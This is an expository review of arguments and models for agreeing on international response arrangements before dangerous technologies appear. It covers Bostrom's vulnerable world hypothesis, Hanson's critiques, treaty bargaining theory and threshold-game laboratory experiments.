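# Pre-agreed international response arrangements for dangerous technological vulnerabilities

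## The argument against waiting for the alarm

Pre-agreed international response arrangements are rules, contact channels, powers or plans that states agree on before a danger exists and activate when it appears. Here the danger is a technological vulnerability, a level of technology at which great destruction becomes likely unless governments put special countermeasures in place. A cheap method of making a lethal pathogen would create one, as would a weapon that let a state destroy a rival's forces without fear of retaliation. The alternative is ad hoc cooperation, in which governments begin to negotiate only once they can see the danger.

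The best-known case against relying on ad hoc cooperation is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, trace an early form of the worry to Bertrand Russell's 1945 House of Lords speech on the atomic bomb.

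Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a condition in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems that involve vital national interests, and people and governments have a wide range of motives, a few of them murderous. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

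### Easy nukes and safe first strike

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to build one. Szilard could not have kept the secret by staying silent, because other physicists would have reached the same idea, and he could not have persuaded them to stop without telling them why. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the excluded researchers would have wondered why, and some would have guessed the reason.

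Szilard faces an information hazard in this story. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Even an idea without a blueprint can be hazardous, because a competent team may need to know little more than that a bomb is possible.

Once the method is public, the outcome depends on what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the small fraction of people who would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or more than eight thousand in a population of eight billion. Even without coordinating, a few hundred of them could devastate civilisation if each destroyed a city. The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to create a vulnerability. A weapon that takes five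 semi-skilled people a year to build might not create one if it is a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but it would if it is a pathogen that kills billions.

The main defence against easy nukes is extraordinarily far-reaching policing. Bostrom imagines a necklace of cameras and microphones that everyone must wear, with software monitoring the feeds for suspicious movements. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price falls to about $140 per person a year. States could build much of this separately, but they would need to agree with each other if a single misuse anywhere could kill billions, because one government that declined to police its citizens would then expose everyone else.

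"Safe first strike" is a different kind of problem, because the danger comes from the state itself. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate, and many strategists credit this with keeping the Cold War stable. Suppose instead that submarines had been easy to track, warheads had been more fragile, and nobody could have detected a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well and destroyed the other. War could then start even if neither government wanted it, because each might suspect that the other would strike out of fear. The safer the first strike, the less suspicion it would take to make waiting seem more dangerous than attacking.

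Better policing at home does nothing about this, and a state that disarms alone makes itself an easier target. Only a commitment that binds both sides removes the reason to strike, and each side has to be able to check that the other is keeping it. Bostrom suggests either dismantling all the weapons under inspection or leaving a reserve with a global institution. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter restatement by Bostrom and van der Merwe from 2021, adds that if the weapons are also easy to hide, the rivals may be unable to design any inspection scheme that they would trust.

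### The timing argument

Bostrom doubts that states would cooperate in time if they waited until the danger was plain. A government could disagree, and so choose to wait even if it accepts that someone may invent a technology that would by default destroy civilization.

After the alarm, somebody must explain why an arrangement is necessary and answer objections to it. Governments must then negotiate a version that each can accept, work out the details, and build the institutions to run it. A state that gains by staying out can delay the rest, and so can domestic opponents. Bostrom thinks such delays can last for decades, and that by the time the last holdout agrees, a state that agreed earlier may have changed its mind.

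A response organised after the alarm has to fit into the warning interval, the time between a vulnerability becoming clear to those who must act and the moment when countermeasures must work. Bostrom imagines a laboratory that publishes a result in a leading journal and a blogger who explains, a week later, how anybody could use it for mass destruction. The lead time might then be hours or days. It could even be negative, because some governments will not accept evidence that leaves room for denial until the damage has begun. And if a proper explanation would reveal how to cause the destruction, the people who understand the danger cannot explain it to the people whose consent they need.

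Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) uses a thought experiment to show why short warning need not be a fluke. It describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each under a thin inert coat. Fire is unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea of a planet-wide blaze absurd. But burning magnesium can draw oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so anyone who makes a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight. In learning the chemistry that reveals the danger, the inhabitants would also learn how to start the fire.

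Bostrom makes his argument in prose. A little notation, which is not his, shows what it turns on. Let *W* be the warning interval, *N* the time states need to explain, bargain and bring in holdouts, *S* the time they need to set up the machinery, and *A* the time they need to activate machinery that already exists. Ad hoc cooperation can work only if

*N* + *S* ≤ *W*,

whereas a pre-agreed arrangement needs only

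*A* ≤ *W*.

If, hypothetically, a response takes two years to negotiate and one year to build, a six-month warning is too short for either, but it leaves ample time for a two-week activation of a response already in place. Both the negotiating and the building must be finished in time, but that isn't sufficient, because the treaty may still be too weak or the parties may break it.

If *W* is negative, neither inequality can hold, because activation time cannot be less than zero. Preparation can still help, but only by changing *W*. In ad hoc talks, "those who must act" include every government whose consent the deal requires, and often their parliaments and publics too. An arrangement made beforehand can authorise a few officials to act on evidence that nobody else has seen, so *W* is counted from an earlier point. The other remedy is a countermeasure that runs all the time and needs no alarm,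 such as Bostrom's surveillance necklace when fully switched on.

### From a contact list to binding powers

Bostrom concludes that general protection requires strong global governance, which goes far beyond a treaty with an emergency clause. Such governance would have to be able to settle the most serious disputes between states even when they have powerful reasons to defect. Bostrom and van der Merwe say this could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful single state, or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they do not choose among them. But the inequality supports any arrangement that moves work from after the alarm to before it, including much more modest ones.

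| Arrangement | What states settle beforehand | What they still have to settle after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Contact list | Whom to call, and by what channel | Nearly everything |
| Notification duty | Which events to report, to whom and how fast | Whether to respond, and how |
| Duty to consult | The trigger (the condition that activates the duty), the forum and the deadline | The substance of any decision |
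| Prepared plan | Roles, supplies and draft measures | Consent to carry out the plan |
| Inspection rights | Who may enter which sites, and on what evidence | What to do about the findings |
| Binding powers | Who may order a halt, and who enforces it | Whether to invoke the power |

The right-hand column shows why activation time alone is not enough to judge an arrangement. Officials can pick up a hotline in minutes, but if the hotline is all they have, most of *N* and *S* still remains. Binding powers leave very little of either, but in exchange, states give up their veto over what happens next.

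Bostrom accepts that it makes sense to start with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. One example, from his essay with van der Merwe, is more money and verification powers for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. He adds that such measures cover only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a while.

### Objections and replies

A technology more dangerous than nuclear weapons might strengthen states' will to cooperate, but it might also strengthen their reasons to use it or to stay out of any agreement. Bostrom raises the objection that states have failed to remove the risk of nuclear war only because it was never great enough to make them act, and that a greater risk would. He calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". For decades both superpowers accepted that an accident or a crisis could annihilate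 them, and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms but achieved only limited disarmament.

The Cold War is weaker evidence than Bostrom's main text implies. In a note he reports that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two scholars of international security, think the chance of nuclear war was low throughout. If they are right, governments that kept their arsenals may have been content with deterrence, and we would learn little from the case about what states do when they want a way out. The inequality is a better answer to the optimist. Frightened governments may bargain faster, which shortens *N*, but fear shortens *S* much less because inspectors still need training. The fear may also require a disaster. Bostrom expects that the public would back almost any measure after the loss of a few cities, and that without such proof the will to act might never form.

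The success of the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is compatible with Bostrom's argument about timing. Ozone loss builds up gradually, so states had years to negotiate, while his argument concerns dangers that leave too little time for that. Bostrom concedes the success in a footnote, beside the much poorer record on global warming, and does not try to explain it away.

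One dominant state might also skip the negotiations and impose a solution alone. Bostrom agrees that this could be faster, but argues that a state able to impose its will on the whole world already amounts to a weak or latent form of global governance, so the case doesn't support waiting. The state would need to have become dominant before the alarm, and everyone else would have to live under its dominance afterwards.

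The most serious objection is that an authority with standing powers to act instantly in an emergency could also use them when there is no emergency. Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could simply switch it on. As safeguards, he proposes requiring permission from several independent parties before the system runs and showing each official only the information the task requires. He also argues that building such a system carefully in advance could prevent a cruder one from being built in a panic, and that even a net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. He does not estimate the risks on either side, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them already well known.

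These dangers deserve more discussion than that, particularly at world scale. Econlib (2005), an economics site, published an argument that totalitarian regimes last only if they solve the problem of succession. While freer states exist, a regime must either expose its future leaders to outside influence or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would not face this choice, because there would be no states outside it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarian repression radicalises people into the apocalyptic residual, whose size Bostrom treats as more or less given. Surveillance could then enlarge the group it is meant to catch. Ćirković takes the idea from a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, and it remains a conjecture. All these dangers grow as one moves down the table, and a contact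 list alone could not sustain a tyranny.

### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom's paper in November 2018, while it was still a draft, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Many people in technology were warning that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms. He appended a claim by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also appended a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the assault rifle and the nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per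 dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

This is good evidence against the claim that easy nukes are visibly approaching. It does not apply to safe first strike, where the actors are states, and it cannot settle whether a black ball exists, because people would also see a flat record just before drawing one. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

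Hanson also cites the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law. Some unlikely catastrophes are reasons for more governance, but others, such as a world regime that nobody can dislodge, are reasons for less, and he sees no good way to weigh them against each other. He suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, pointing to policymakers' response to fears about nanotechnology. If he is right, this counts against both ad hoc cooperation and standing bodies. Hanson would prefer to make governance more competent first.

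His later posts bear more directly on arrangements that may wait a long time for their emergency. In *Will World Government Rot?* Hanson observes that large software systems and legal codes grow more tangled and harder to change with age, and asks whether global governance would too. In terms of the inequality, this means that *A* is not constant. The two-week activation that negotiators promise at signing may take two months twenty years later, when the staff have retired and nobody has rehearsed. Hanson wonders whether simple, modular systems would last better. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he doubts that present forms of government could manage a whole world for long, and fears a competent world government with bad values more than an inept one. *Dangers of Competent Governance* explains this fear by arguing that societies compete less where government works well, and that a society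 with harmful goals can then pursue them further.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case for preparing depends first on how likely it is that a vulnerability lies ahead. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present levels of governance. He treats the two views as ends of a continuum and does not claim to know where on it the truth lies. The likelihood matters most for the more ambitious arrangements, because a modest chance of such a vulnerability is reason enough to keep a list of telephone numbers but a much weaker reason to build a world authority.

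Bostrom supports the claim that warning will be short with scenarios rather than a record of past discoveries. Ćirković disputes the assumption behind it, arguing that inventions depend on one another in ways that people can study. He thinks researchers should therefore map the space of possible technologies and find the black balls before anyone draws them. A good map would lengthen *W*, perhaps by enough to make ad hoc talks workable. But it would also be a guide to the most destructive things anyone could build, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can create information hazards.

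It is also unclear whether states could agree beforehand on measures they could not agree on afterwards. Bostrom advises using quiet times to prepare, but these preparations need the consent of other states. Early talks would allow more time, but they would involve the same holdouts, with no visible danger to push them towards agreement. Argument alone cannot show whether the extra time would outweigh the lack of urgency.

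The negotiators must also write rules for a technology that they cannot describe. A narrow trigger may miss the technology when it arrives, and a broad one may go off so often that governments learn to ignore it. The negotiators must also rely on the parties to keep the agreement when they would gain by breaking it. In a "safe first strike" scenario, the advantage of striking first makes an agreement necessary but also tempts states to cheat on it, and a short activation time does not remove that temptation. Bostrom therefore asks for inspection and enforcement as well as promises, though states find inspection and enforcement the hardest to grant.

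## Models and laboratory games of cooperation before and after a discovery

Early agreement saves time, and it may also be easier to reach. A government that does not yet know whether it will make a dangerous discovery may accept rules that it would reject after making one. If so, ad hoc cooperation might fail even with a long warning interval, because the state that holds the discovery may have nothing to gain from talks. Economists and political scientists have modeled this possibility, and a few have tested related ideas in laboratory experiments with students.

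### Two states and one discovery

Suppose two rival states are doing similar research, and one of them will find a technique that it could use against the other. If the finder exploits it, the finder gains 6 and the other state loses 10. If the finder shows restraint, both get 0. The numbers are invented, but the important point is that exploitation benefits the finder while doing more harm than good overall.

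Before the discovery, each state thinks it has an even chance of being the finder. In a world without rules it therefore expects

½ × 6 + ½ × (−10) = −2.

A ban that both sides keep would give each state 0, so both sign. Once a state knows that it is the finder, it compares 6 with 0 and refuses, even though its values and the treaty on offer haven't changed.

The early deal depends on what each state believes about its chances of being the finder. Without a ban, a state that puts its chance at *p* expects 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 10. This is positive when *p* is above 62.5 per cent, so a state that confident refuses the ban even before the discovery. Both states can be that confident, although at least one must be wrong because their true chances add up to 100 per cent. If each believes its chance is 70 per cent, each expects to gain 1.2 without a ban, and both stay out of one that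 would save them a combined 4. Secrecy about research makes this mistake easier.

If both states know which one is ahead, the one behind can pay the leader to sign the ban. If the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race, its expected payoff without a ban is 1.2 and the other state's is −5.2, so any payment between 1.2 and 5.2 leaves both better off than they would be without a ban.

But payments can also work after the discovery, which weakens the case for agreeing early. The finder stands to gain 6 and the other state to lose 10, so a payment of 8 in return for restraint leaves both better off than exploitation would. Averaged over the two possible finders, each state expects 0, exactly as under an early ban. However, the finder could take the money and exploit the technique anyway, or ask for more next year. The prospect of payment also gives each state a reason to race to be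 first, which a ban that holds would remove. The finder ends up with 8 and the other state with −8, a gap of 16, so each state would spend up to 1.6 to raise its chance of being first by ten percentage points. If both do so, their efforts cancel out and the money is wasted.

A finder that has signed still gains 6 by exploiting the technique, minus any penalty for breaking its promise. It will keep the promise only if that penalty exceeds 6, or 12 if other states would detect only half of all breaches. Early talks make states more willing to sign, but they don't by themselves create the penalty. Estimating how often real states keep such promises requires historical evidence.

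### The veil of uncertainty

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan named this effect the "veil of uncertainty" in 1985 (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010, *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*). It is related to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Behind a veil of uncertainty, people know who they are but cannot tell how a rule will affect them. The effects become harder to predict as a rule covers more cases and lasts longer. For example, a country whose laboratory is about to run an experiment knows it would lose from a ban on that experiment, but it can't easily tell whether it would lose from a rule about any sufficiently destructive discovery in the next fifty years.

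Oran Young applied the idea to relations between states. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states manage to build arrangements for some cross-border problems but not for others that look much the same, and treated the process as "institutional bargaining". According to Finus and Pintassilgo, he later argued that states agree more easily while they do not know how the gains and losses will be distributed.

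They examined this view with a model of pollution, which they built on earlier work by Na and Shin. Each country gets a benefit equal to the world's total effort multiplied by its own benefit parameter, and pays a cost equal to half the square of its own effort. (This sets their cost parameter to one.) Treaty members choose the efforts that are best for the members jointly, and outsiders suit themselves. With three countries whose parameters turn out to be 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives these payoffs:

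| Country's benefit parameter | If it joins the other two | If it stays out and they go on without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Average (what each expects before learning its parameter) | 18 | 17 |

Before the three countries learn their parameters, each does slightly better by joining a treaty, so they all sign. If they wait until they know their parameters, the country that benefits least stays out. No treaty between any two of them is stable, so none of them cooperate.

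Finus and Pintassilgo then showed that much of this depends on the number of countries and on whether members can pay each other. With more than three countries, a treaty signed behind the veil still attracts only three members, compared with two if the countries wait, which is a small improvement in a world of nearly two hundred states. Payments among members weaken the result further. In the table, the country with parameter 3 gains 13.5 from the full treaty, so it can give 10.5 to the country that would otherwise stay out and still gain. With such payments, waiting no longer produces smaller treaties, and with nine or more countries it produces larger ones.

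The effect of learning first also depends on what the countries are uncertain about. If they know the problem will affect them all alike but not how serious it is, learning first does not shrink the treaty and lets them choose their efforts better. The veil is therefore a reason to agree before states know who will gain, but not before they know how bad the danger is. A dangerous discovery would usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. In one version of the model, where countries differ in their costs and cannot pay each other, the best results come when countries sign first and set their efforts after learning the facts. This favours an arrangement that commits states to act together but leaves the measures open. However, the model assumes that all members comply, even a country that learns it will get nothing from the treaty, so it cannot be used to predict whether that country would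 break its word.

A laboratory study provides similar evidence about the first step, reaching agreement. Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo (2021), in *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements*, used a sequential dictator game, in which players take turns dividing a resource and later players have no say. Asking the players to agree behind a veil of ignorance was very effective at bringing them to a sustainable solution.

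### Why a long future cuts both ways

A finder could lose more than 6 from a breach if states meet again, which is the usual explanation in international relations for why they cooperate. A finder that exploits its discovery today may lose the benefits of cooperation for years afterwards, and it will hold back if it cares enough about those years. Political scientists call this the "shadow of the future". Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each side can leave the other's satellites alone because it knows that the other could shoot back.

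Fearon accepts this but thinks it leaves out half of the problem. States have to agree on a treaty before they can enforce it, and there are almost always many possible versions that every side would prefer to no treaty. The sides rank these versions differently, and each has reason to hide how little it would settle for. Fearon therefore models cooperation as bargaining over the terms, followed by enforcement. A longer future makes enforcement easier because retaliation counts for more, but it makes bargaining harder because states will have to live with the terms for longer, so a better deal is worth waiting for.

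Suppose a treaty would bring a state a benefit of 3 a year under one draft and 4 a year under another. The state loses 3 for each year it holds out for the better draft. If the treaty is to run for two years, the better draft brings only 2 more in total, so the state should settle. If it is to run for twenty, the better draft brings 20 more, and stalling for several years can be worthwhile if the state thinks the others will give way.

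This makes it harder for states to agree on arrangements long before any danger appears. Such an arrangement would last a long time, so every clause would matter more, while delay would seem to do almost no harm. If the discovery in the worked example has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in any given year, each state loses only 0.04 on average from a year's delay. After the alarm, the loss from delay would be large. Fearon suggests that his account may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the older theory does.

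According to the veil-of-uncertainty argument, permanent rules are easier to accept because nobody can foresee whom they will hurt, but Fearon expects states to fight harder over them. Both can be right about different clauses. Governments may not know who will make the discovery, and so have no quarrel over what the finder must do. But they can foresee who would pay for the inspectors, how many votes each country would have, and whose laboratories the inspectors would visit most, so uncertainty does not make those clauses easier to accept.

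States can reduce the stakes by making treaties short. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that governments may refuse to commit at all if they expect events to change what they get out of a treaty, and that a fixed duration insures them against this. A country that has done badly can renegotiate when the term ends. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* finds that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate also plays a significant role in duration. For dangerous discoveries, the drawback of a fixed term is that a finder can keep quiet until the treaty expires and then decline to renew it, without breaking a promise.

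An escape clause is more flexible, because it lets a state temporarily suspend its obligations. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* presents a model in which governments set trade barriers repeatedly and sometimes come under unexpected political pressure at home. Agreements in the model are easier to reach and last longer if governments can deviate temporarily by accepting a penalty fixed in advance. The penalty must be high enough to stop governments from deviating whenever they like, but low enough that they will sometimes accept it rather than leave the agreement.

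In the worked example, the price might be full compensation of 10. A finder that would gain 6 would then hold back. If the discovery had a civilian use worth 12, the finder would go ahead, pay the 10 and keep 2, and the other state would be no worse off. This result is sensible for tariffs but makes little sense for a technique that destroys cities, because nobody can compensate the victims and a single use of the escape clause might do too much damage for the agreement to continue. An escape clause fits a notification duty better. A state might be allowed to delay a report for a few days for national security reasons, provided it gave inspectors a full account afterwards.

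### Dangers that nobody listed

The two states in the example know what they are banning, but real negotiators would not. Economists call an agreement an incomplete contract if it does not specify what the parties must do in every situation, either because they cannot foresee the situations or because an outsider could not verify which one had occurred. Suppose a treaty names pathogens and nuclear materials, and these cover 70 per cent of the discoveries with the payoffs in the example. Even if everyone obeys the treaty, each state still expects to lose 0.6, which is the remaining 30 per cent of 2. The loss could be higher, because a finder has an incentive to argue that the treaty does not cover its discovery.

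Longer lists help only up to a point. They may also reduce states' uncertainty about whom the treaty will affect, since each new item shows some country that its own research is the target. States could instead leave the dangers undefined and give a panel the power to declare that a discovery falls under the treaty, together with a deadline and an interim duty to stop work. This covers unforeseen discoveries, but governments must agree in advance to accept unpredictable judgements from people they may not trust. The bargaining is likely to shift to the choice of panel members, where every state can see its interests clearly.

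A prepared response might also make dangerous work more attractive. Insurers use the term "moral hazard" for people's tendency to take less care to avoid a loss when they have cover against it. For example, a research programme might be worth 1 to the state that runs it but carry a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cause that state a loss of 20. The expected loss is 2, which exceeds the programme's value, so the state does not go ahead. If an international arrangement promised experts, vaccines and equipment that would cut the state's loss to 8, the expected loss would fall to 0.8 and the programme would look worthwhile. Neighbouring states would then face a 10 per cent chance of a nearby accident that they did not face before.

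How serious this is depends on whether fear of its own losses restrained the state. The prospect of help will not make a government more reckless if it thinks an accident is impossible, or encourage a terrorist who wants the damage. But expecting help also gives a state more reason to report an accident promptly rather than hide it. Insurers limit moral hazard by inspecting their clients and making them bear part of the loss, and states could likewise reserve help for countries that had admitted inspectors. In an epidemic, however, the threat to withhold help would be hard to believe, because the neighbours would need to contain the outbreak to protect themselves.

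### A catastrophe with a known threshold

In the worked example, the finder profits from the harm it does. Many other disasters would hurt everyone, including the state whose negligence let them happen. The economist Scott Barrett has studied when fear of such a disaster is enough to make states cooperate.

The ordinary theory of climate treaties is gloomy. Each country pays the whole cost of its own efforts but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it prefers to let others do the work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, adds a cliff edge to this model. Let *q* be a country's own effort, *Q* the total effort of all *N* countries, *b* the benefit to each country from every unit of total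 effort, and *c* a measure of how fast costs rise. The country's payoff is

*bQ* − *cq*²/2 if *Q* reaches the threshold *T*, and

*bQ* − *cq*²/2 − *X* if it does not,

where *X* is the damage that a catastrophe does to each country. Without *X*, a selfish country would stop at an effort of *b*/*c*. Now suppose that all the other countries are doing their equal share of *T*. If our country slacks off, the world falls short and it suffers *X*. Comparing the two payoffs shows that it will do its share as long as

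*X* ≥ (*c*/2)(*T*/*N* − *b*/*c*)².

The second bracket is the extra effort the threshold requires, beyond what the country would have made anyway. If the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of that effort, no country gains by free riding on the others.

A second stable outcome remains, in which every country does little because no country can reach the threshold alone. The remaining problem is therefore one of coordination. All the countries prefer the safe outcome, but each has to be confident that the others are aiming for it. A treaty is well suited to building that confidence, and it needs no special penalties because missing the threshold is itself a sufficient penalty. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) similarly argues that for "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contributions count most, an alliance or treaty can help its members simply by sending them signals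 to guide their actions.

Barrett finds that coordination normally collapses if nobody knows where the threshold for catastrophe is. A country that does slightly less than its share then makes the catastrophe only a little more likely, rather than certain, and the saving may be worth the risk. Every other country can reason the same way. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect, as long as the average damage is the same.

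Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario only partly fits the model. If one unpoliced country is enough to cause disaster, the threshold is clear, because every state must do its part. But if some governments suspect that policing 95 per cent of the world would be enough, each may hope to belong to the other 5 per cent. A safe first strike does not fit the model at all, because the attacker expects to escape the damage and so fear of a shared disaster does not restrain it.

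### The laboratory games

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the original experiment in 2008, and Barrett describes it in his paper. Students played in groups of six for ten rounds, starting with €40 each. In each round they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without talking to each other. If the account held at least €120 at the end, they kept the rest of their money. If not, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing all of it. A player would keep €4 on average if nobody paid anything, and would certainly keep €20 if everybody paid €2 a round. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

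Barrett attributes the failures to the ban on communication. He models a treaty in a simplified version of the game, where players pay once and can choose any amount. Under the treaty, each of the six members pays €20. If one leaves, the other five cut their payments to €84 in total, and the leaver must supply the missing €36 or face the 90 per cent risk. Either way, the leaver can expect to end up with €4, compared with €20 for staying in, so nobody leaves.

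Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested the effect of communication on 240 students in groups of six. They kept the €40 and the €120 target but lowered the risk of loss to 50 per cent. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In half of the groups it charged everyone the same, and in the other half it charged three players €4 a round and the other three nothing, which left some players poorer than others. Some groups could also announce what they meant to contribute, once after the third round and once after the seventh, but the announcements did not bind anyone. Each treatment had ten groups:

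| | No pledges | Non-binding pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of pledges dramatic, which is a little strong for so few groups. With pledges, 13 of 20 groups succeeded, compared with 7 of 20 without, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The details of play are more persuasive. Groups whose members kept close to their pledges succeeded more often. Rich players who moved first also made a difference in the unequal groups, where rich players' fourth-round payments averaged €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. After the game, 90 per cent of the poor players but only 62 per cent of the rich ones agreed that the rich should pay more. In terms of Fearon's two phases, the players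 had trouble with bargaining as well as with paying.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) is the most direct test of Barrett's theory. The researchers put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and each chip contributed earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before playing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding. If all ten gave 15 chips, each took home €32.50, and if nobody gave anything, each took home €16. The researchers did not mention climate change to the players, so they regard the results as relevant to other dangerous thresholds too.

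In some groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. The group would have done best to give the full 200 chips and so avoid any risk of catastrophe. But a player who gave only 10 chips while the others gave 20 would save €9.50 and raise that risk by 10 percentage points, at an expected cost of €1.50. Most players recognized this incentive to give less. They proposed higher targets than players in groups with a known threshold, an average of 166 chips against 152, but contributed about half as much, 77 against 151.

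Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which theory predicts that cooperation breaks down. If everyone is giving enough to be safe, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, the chip's price less the player's own share of the benefit. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips, holding back that chip also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*, at an expected cost of €15/*R*. Cooperation can therefore last only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, which means *R* can be no more than about 15.8. It should hold when the threshold lies between 145 and 155 chips, but break down when the range widens to between 140 and 160.

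| Threshold, in chips | Loss per player | Groups that were certain to avoid it | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

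The results for a threshold of 150 and for the range of 100 to 200, with a loss of €15, match those of 2012 and probably come from the same sessions. The new evidence comes from the three ranges in between. It fits the prediction well, although only four groups in the 145 to 155 range made themselves completely safe. The other six still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. Pledges were non-binding in every group, but nearly all players kept them when the threshold was certain, and most did not when it was very uncertain (last column). Players who faced a known threshold used pledges to tell each other their plans, whereas the others used them mainly to get other people to contribute. Even with a known threshold, two groups failed, each because one player broke a pledge.

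Better science could help by narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie, but Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a tipping point tend to arrive late, when few options remain. With a dangerous discovery, states would learn enough to cooperate only when the warning interval was nearly over. The two propose instead building penalties into the treaty, such as restrictions on trade with countries that stay out. If the penalties outweigh what a country gains by free riding, joining becomes the better choice once enough others have joined, wherever the threshold lies.

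Uncertainty may also be deliberate. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which studies groups that face an uncertain threshold and costly information, suggests that misinformation may be a more pressing source of such uncertainty than nature. If Barrett and Dannenberg are right, a government could block a deal by spreading doubt about where the danger begins, without denying the danger itself. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), which studies persuasion by AI, puts players in groups of five and threatens them with a fictional flood that strikes with 80 per cent probability if they contribute too little. Neither study tests commitments that players make before they know their positions, and no such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

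### From students to states

These experiments are best at showing the effect of changing one thing. The students in different treatments came from the same population and played for similar sums, so if cooperation disappears when the threshold becomes uncertain, the uncertainty is very likely the reason. Barrett and Dannenberg also predicted roughly where cooperation would disappear before they ran the games, so the result is less likely to be an accident.

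The success rates are much weaker evidence about governments. Even for students at the University of Magdeburg, where both Tavoni's team and Barrett and Dannenberg ran their sessions, eight successes in ten groups are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The players risked tens of euros that the researchers had given them, whereas a government risks its country's safety and its own hold on power. It is unclear whether those stakes would make a government more careful or more suspicious. It must also satisfy parliaments, armed forces and voters, who may disagree about the deal.

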